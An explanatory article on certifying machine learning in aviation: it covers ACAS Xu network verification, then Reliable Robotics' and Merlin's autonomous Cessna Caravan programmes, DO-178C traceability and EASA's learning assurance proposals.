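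Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used closed-loop verification, which covers a whole encounter instead of a single advisory. They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the networks, which left a finite number of network inputs. They then worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. If no encounter can start in any of those states, the rounded system is safe.

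When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred without the rounding. The prototype had passed most of the individual checks but could still allow collisions. This is strong evidence that a list of correct advisories doesn't prove a system is safe, though it comes from an early prototype.

### Faults in the table itself

A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its mistakes, so proving that the two agree cannot reveal them. While testing their networks, Julian and colleagues found that the table often split an alert in two by declaring the aircraft clear of conflict before the danger had passed and then ordering another turn. They corrected the table's scores and retrained the networks.

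Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters with realistic sensor noise. The corrected table led to a near mid-air collision in 1.47 of every 10,000 encounters, and the final networks in 1.45. This difference is too small to establish which is safer. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 percent of encounters compared with 2.7 percent for the table.

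The network is not always wrong when it disagrees with the table. The table gives the same advisory everywhere around each grid point and then changes abruptly, while a network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near collision.

### Falling back on the table

Engineers can use both the networks and the table. They divide the inputs into small regions and try to prove that the network gives the table's advisory throughout each one. The aircraft uses the network in regions where the proof succeeds and stored entries from the original table in the rest. This resembles a guard around a learned planner, except that engineers decide before flight when to switch to the fallback.

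The hybrid saves space only if the proofs succeed almost everywhere. At four bytes per number, the full table takes up 2.4 gigabytes, so a limit of 120 megabytes leaves room for about 5 percent of it. Proofs are most likely to fail where the table switches from one advisory to another, because the network would have to switch at exactly the same place. Engineers could accept either advisory near such a boundary, but they would then have to show that both are safe there. The hybrid also inherits any faults in the table.

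Engineers may be able to do without the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the tables into diagrams of yes-or-no questions. These diagrams save space by storing repeated patterns only once, and they can reproduce a table exactly. If an exact diagram fits on the aircraft's computer and runs fast enough, engineers don't need to prove anything about a network's approximation.

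### Why the method does not carry over to camera images

The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so engineers can define "close ahead and approaching" as a range of distances, angles and speeds. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so to prove that a network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of all others. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why developers train networks on examples. A faster verifier would not solve this problem, because engineers would still have no property for it to check.

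For images, researchers usually verify robustness instead. They take a picture labelled by a person and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The competition includes networks trained for this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classifies 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0 percent stay correct if each pixel changes by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

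Robustness helps against slight noise and some deliberate tampering, but it covers only pictures nearly identical to the chosen ones. A pedestrian who turns sideways or puts on a dark coat changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. Another test in the competition covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Engineers can still state useful properties for a planner that, like ACAS Xu, receives distances and speeds. In a car, though, those numbers often come from learned perception, and if they are wrong, neither a proof about the planner nor Mobileye's safety formula can guarantee safety.

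One way around this is to describe images with a few numbers. In a competition test called cGAN, a trained generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Because the two networks together have only five inputs, a verifier can prove that the estimate stays close to the intended distance throughout a small range of inputs. The best tools decided 20 of the 21 checks. A similar test uses generated images to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

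These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. If its training images contained no fog, the proofs may not apply to a vehicle in fog. The objection about training data therefore now applies to the generator.

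## Reliable Robotics and Merlin: certifying aircraft without and with machine learning

The engineers who verified the ACAS Xu networks could compare them with a table of intended answers. No such table exists for some of a pilot's other tasks, such as understanding an air traffic controller over the radio. Two American companies are automating the single-engine Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. Reliable Robotics, of Mountain View, California, leaves the radio to a person and uses no machine learning in flight. Merlin, of Boston, has trained a model to handle the radio. Neither has yet obtained final approval.

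### An autopilot that stays on

"We don't use AI on the airplane," Robert Rose, Reliable's chief executive, told NBAA, a business aviation association. His company's autopilot stays on from engine start to shutdown, including while the aircraft taxis, takes off and lands.

Because the autopilot controls the whole flight, engineers can build safety limits into it instead of adding a separate guard. Rose says the autopilot keeps the aircraft in conditions where it can fly safely and rejects any flight plan that would hit terrain. To avoid other aircraft, Reliable Robotics combines its own radar with ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. ACAS X works from precalculated data, so using it is consistent with Rose's statement.

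His statement covers only what runs in flight. NBAA describes developers who use machine learning on the ground to help design algorithms, which then run unchanged on the aircraft. A frozen neural network also runs unchanged, so that alone does not distinguish the two companies. A more useful test is whether engineers can read the finished software and trace each part to a requirement.

### Moving the pilot to the ground

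Reliable's first product keeps a pilot in the cockpit. AOPA's *FAA approves Reliable Robotics' path to autonomy certification* describes that pilot's role as handling abnormal procedures. A second stage moves the pilot to a ground station.

The autopilot still flies the aircraft in the second stage. The remote pilot supervises it, responds to air traffic control and remains responsible for safety, according to Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*. Reliable Robotics' accounts differ on how much the aircraft does by itself when another aircraft comes close. One describes a system that resolves traffic conflicts autonomously, while a later one describes alerts and guidance that help the remote pilot avoid them.

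The remote pilot depends on a data link. Reliable uses two satellite networks, Iridium and Viasat, and adds ground-based links near busy airports. A power failure on the aircraft could still cut off every link at once.

In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the certification basis, the rules that Reliable Robotics' first product must meet. In April 2026, the company announced that the FAA had also accepted its plans and methods for showing compliance, and that it was now delivering the evidence. The target for approval has moved from 2025, as reported in AIN's *Reliable Robotics Wins Military Airworthiness Approval for Remotely Piloted Caravan* (2024), to 2028, as reported in AIN's *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System* (2026).

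In October 2026, Rose expected the first product to be certified in 18 to 24 months and the remote-pilot stage to be at least three years away, according to *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026). He expected the radar to be separately certified and ready for service by the end of 2027.

Rose told NBAA that the challenge is to get from one failure in 100 missions, which may be acceptable for a prototype, to one in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate through flight alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Reliable Robotics therefore needs evidence about how its engineers designed the system, as well as test flights.

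In 2023, a Reliable Robotics Caravan taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed with nobody aboard, in about 12 minutes. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, with observers on the ground. Daleo (2026) reports in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that Reliable flew a demonstration in October 2026 at Albuquerque's main airport, which handles military and civilian traffic. The FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*. The flight was part of a federal programme that lets Reliable carry cargo before its system is certified and gives the FAA data for future standards.

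### Merlin's learned model for the radio

AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* describes two components of Merlin's system. The flight control computer directs the aircraft's path. The automated communication system interprets an air traffic controller's spoken instructions, generates replies, and converts headings, altitudes and airspeeds into commands for the flight control computer.

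Merlin uses machine learning for language processing. The rest of the software follows the conventional approval process, according to slides by an engineer working on Merlin's certification (Pages, in *Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ*). Merlin's aircraft is therefore another mixed system, in which a learned component passes commands to conventional software.

Suppose a controller says "turn left heading two seven zero" after an aircraft's call sign. The learned part has to work out that the call is for this aircraft and that the heading is 270 degrees. Conventional software can then turn the aircraft to that heading.

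Merlin aims to do without a remote pilot. In a demonstration planned for Morocco, a Caravan is to collect simulated casualties with no pilot aboard and no continuous control from the ground. AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* reports that the aircraft should continue along its authorised route if communications fail.

### What New Zealand has and has not approved

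Merlin is seeking certification first from the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, which coordinates with the FAA so that the United States may later validate the certification. The authority examines the software in successive reviews, called stages of involvement. In August 2026, Merlin announced that it had completed the third stage.

| Milestone | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, 2023 | The software plans |
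| Stage 2, October 2025 | A formal evaluation of about half the flight control software |
| Stage 3, August 2026 | Tests of the flight control and communication software against its requirements |
| Issue paper, August 2026 | The evidence Merlin must provide for its learned language processing |
| Design organisation certificate, August 2026 | Merlin's authority to approve certain design changes itself |

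The stage 2 figure comes from AVweb's *Merlin Advances Toward Certification With New Zealand's CAA*, and *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) reports the certificate. The certificate concerns Merlin's organisation and does not approve the autonomous system.

An issue paper records how a company and a regulator will handle a question that existing rules do not settle. According to Merlin (2026), the company and the authority closed this one, agreeing on what would demonstrate that the AI is safe. That agreement does not mean the authority has accepted the evidence. The third stage also covered the communication system, but Merlin's announcement does not specify whether the tests measured how often the model misunderstands speech.

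One software stage remains, and Merlin also needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* reports that the company has given no date for its first such certificate. The stage 3 tests took place under the rules for smaller aeroplanes, although Merlin's chief executive called the stage "a first for large aircraft autonomy". AIN notes that Merlin has not explained how the tests would count towards approval of a large aircraft.

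### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C is the main document that aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software. It suits the constrained route because engineers who follow it trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Reliable's system, for example, rejects flight plans that would hit terrain. To certify a function like this, engineers first assess how much harm a failure could do and assign a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic effects to E for none. More serious levels require more evidence. The engineers then write a requirement, such as "reject any plan that passes less than 1,000 feet above nearby terrain" (the figure is invented).

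Under a more detailed requirement, the software must find the highest ground within two miles of each part of the route and subtract its height from the planned altitude. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code. Testers check that if the highest ground is at 6,000 feet, the software accepts a plan at 7,000 feet and rejects one at 6,999. They also check that it rejects a plan when terrain data are missing.

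Engineers trace each requirement to its code and tests, and back again. This reveals requirements that have no test and code that has no requirement, which may do something nobody intended. If the margin changes to 1,500 feet, the engineers know which lines and tests to revise. But tracing does not show that the requirement was right. Software with a one-second braking delay like Uber's could pass every test against its written requirements.

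### Where speech recognition breaks the chain

| Link | Terrain check | Speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reject plans less than 1,000 feet above terrain | Identify the heading in any instruction to this aircraft |
| Detailed design | Subtract the height of the ground from the planned altitude | Millions of weights set by training |
| Code | A subtraction and a comparison | General-purpose arithmetic that applies the weights |
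| Tests | Values on either side of the limit | A sample of recordings |

With machine learning, traceability from the requirements breaks at the detailed design. Engineers can require the model to recognise "seven", but they cannot write down how "seven" sounds in every voice and over every radio. Training sets the model's weights instead, and nobody can trace an individual weight to the requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an industry standard for machine learning, also places the break at the detailed design.

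The code that runs the network is easy to trace, but it determines little of the behaviour. One recording may run every line, so complete code coverage is almost no evidence of how the network handles other voices. If the model confuses "five" with "nine", engineers have to retrain it because there is no line to correct. Pages points out that DO-178C has no provision for tests based on data or for keeping training and test data independent.

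Conventional software can catch some of the model's errors, such as a heading above 360 or an altitude below the surrounding hills, but it would accept 210 in place of 270. Pilots guard against this kind of error by reading instructions back to the controller. If Merlin's system generates its reply from the same interpretation that it sends to the flight control computer, the controller could notice the 210. If the model got one heading in 1,000 wrong and controllers missed one wrong read-back in 10, one heading in 10,000 would be wrong and go uncorrected.

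### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to make up for the broken link with evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition as all the actions needed to ensure, with enough confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process so that the learned component reaches its required performance.

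Developers first define the operational design domain (ODD), EASA's term for the conditions in which the learned component must work. EASA calls the conditions in which the whole system must work the "operational domain". The ODD for Merlin's speech model might list accents, speaking rates, levels of radio noise and types of instruction, along with how common each is.

The ODD then becomes the standard for judging the data. A complete dataset includes every condition in the ODD, and a representative one includes them in realistic proportions. These aims can conflict, because recording extra examples of a rare accent to make the data complete also makes that accent more common in the data than on the radio. Developers can correct for this by giving those examples less weight when they estimate the overall error rate.

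Developers next need requirements for performance and robustness. A performance requirement could allow at most one wrong heading in 10,000, and a robustness requirement could be that adding slight hiss to a recording must not change the answer. Developers also need an error limit for each accent, because a good average can hide poor results on a rare accent.

Developers test the finished model on recordings they held back from training. The two sets must be independent as well as separate. If the same controllers speak in both, the model may do well in the test but badly on new voices.

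Monitoring continues in service. For example, an airline could count how often controllers correct the aircraft's read-backs and investigate if the rate rises. EASA's proposal does not allow the model to keep learning in flight. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency expects developers to train updates offline and introduce them through a documented process.

### Checking the coverage of the data

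Suppose Merlin's developers divide their ODD into 8 accents, 3 speaking rates, 4 levels of noise and 12 types of instruction, and record whether another transmission overlaps the call. That gives 8 × 3 × 4 × 12 × 2 = 2,304 combinations. Adding 5 types of radio raises the number to 11,520.

A dataset can contain many examples of every condition and still miss a combination of them, and checking each condition separately would not reveal the gap. Suppose 10 percent of calls are fast, 5 percent are very noisy, 2 percent are in a particular accent and 1 percent contain a particular instruction. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together in one call in a million. In 100,000 recorded calls, even the rarest condition appears about 1,000 times, but there is a 90 percent chance that the combination never appears.

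Filling the gaps takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1 percent, developers need about 300 independent test recordings without an error. For all 2,304 combinations, they need about 690,000 recordings. To show that the error rate in every combination is below one in 10,000, they would need about 69 million.

They could instead check every pair of conditions, such as each accent at each level of noise. There are 302 pairs, and one recording covers 10 of them. This takes far less work, but it may miss an error that arises only when three conditions occur together. Even a check of every combination covers only the conditions that the developers thought to list. If they left out controllers who speak through a face mask, the table would not show the omission.

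This work resembles writing rules because people still have to foresee which differences matter. They then collect and label recordings instead of writing a response to each difference.

### Proposals and a delayed standard

EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends the framework to apply first to the parts of aviation named in the Act and later to others. A second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

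EASA then published a proposed third issue of its guidance on AI on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). These documents are still proposals, so learning assurance is not yet an established way to get an aircraft approved in Europe. Merlin's current application is in New Zealand, where EASA's rules do not apply directly, but Pages lists the agency's work among the efforts that engineers there are following.

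The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, are writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Reports on examples and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

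The first issue will cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze. It will also exclude any function above level C, which applies when a failure would have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee chose these limits because the technology is new. Pages likewise recommends starting with simple models at levels C and D.

### What pilots object to

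The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warns that a model may stop giving answers at the edge of its ODD, or invent them without alerting the user.

Learning assurance only partly addresses this objection, because it can show how often a model is right under stated conditions but not why it was right or wrong in a given case. Merlin's model at least produces a command that people can read. After an incident, investigators could compare the heading it extracted with the controller's recorded words, even if they could not explain how the model made the mistake.

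The association also wants people to keep sole authority over decisions and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority. Better explanations would not remove this objection. Merlin's plan to fly without a pilot aboard or on the ground conflicts with the association's position, however accurate the model is. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve AI that makes decisions before 2035, even where people can override it.

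EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person can realistically do the job, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. The warning applies to Reliable's remote pilots as much as to anyone supervising a learned system.

### What each company gives up

Without learned speech recognition, Reliable needs a person to talk to controllers, which limits how many aircraft one operator can supervise. Wisk, which is developing air taxis, plans for one operator to supervise up to three, and Zipline's pilots in the United States monitor up to six delivery drones. If an operator had three aircraft and each needed the operator on the radio 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need the operator at once about 0.7 percent of the time. With six aircraft, it would be 3.3 percent.

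Reliable could avoid some of this without machine learning. Controllers can already send some instructions as text, which ordinary software can read, and Oxford reports that the company is preparing for new digital flight rules. But this works only where controllers use such messages. It also doesn't handle the abnormal procedures that Reliable's first product assigns to the pilot. Some of these, such as choosing a field to land in after the only engine fails, are hard to write as rules.

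Merlin must prove nearly everything about its flight controls that Reliable must, and also show that its speech model works across the operational design domain. In return, it may be able to fly where data links are poor and run more aircraft with fewer people. The schedules do not yet show how much time the learned component adds. Reliable's target certification date has slipped by three years even though its aircraft use no machine learning, and Merlin has not published a date to compare it with.

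The draft standard's limit at level C gives Merlin another reason to rely on conventional software. A misheard altitude near mountains could be catastrophic, which would put a speech model without safeguards above that limit. To keep the model at level C, engineers would have to show that other parts of the system prevent a misheard instruction from causing a crash. A terrain check like Reliable's could prevent the aircraft from hitting a mountain, but it would also need protection against climbing into other traffic.
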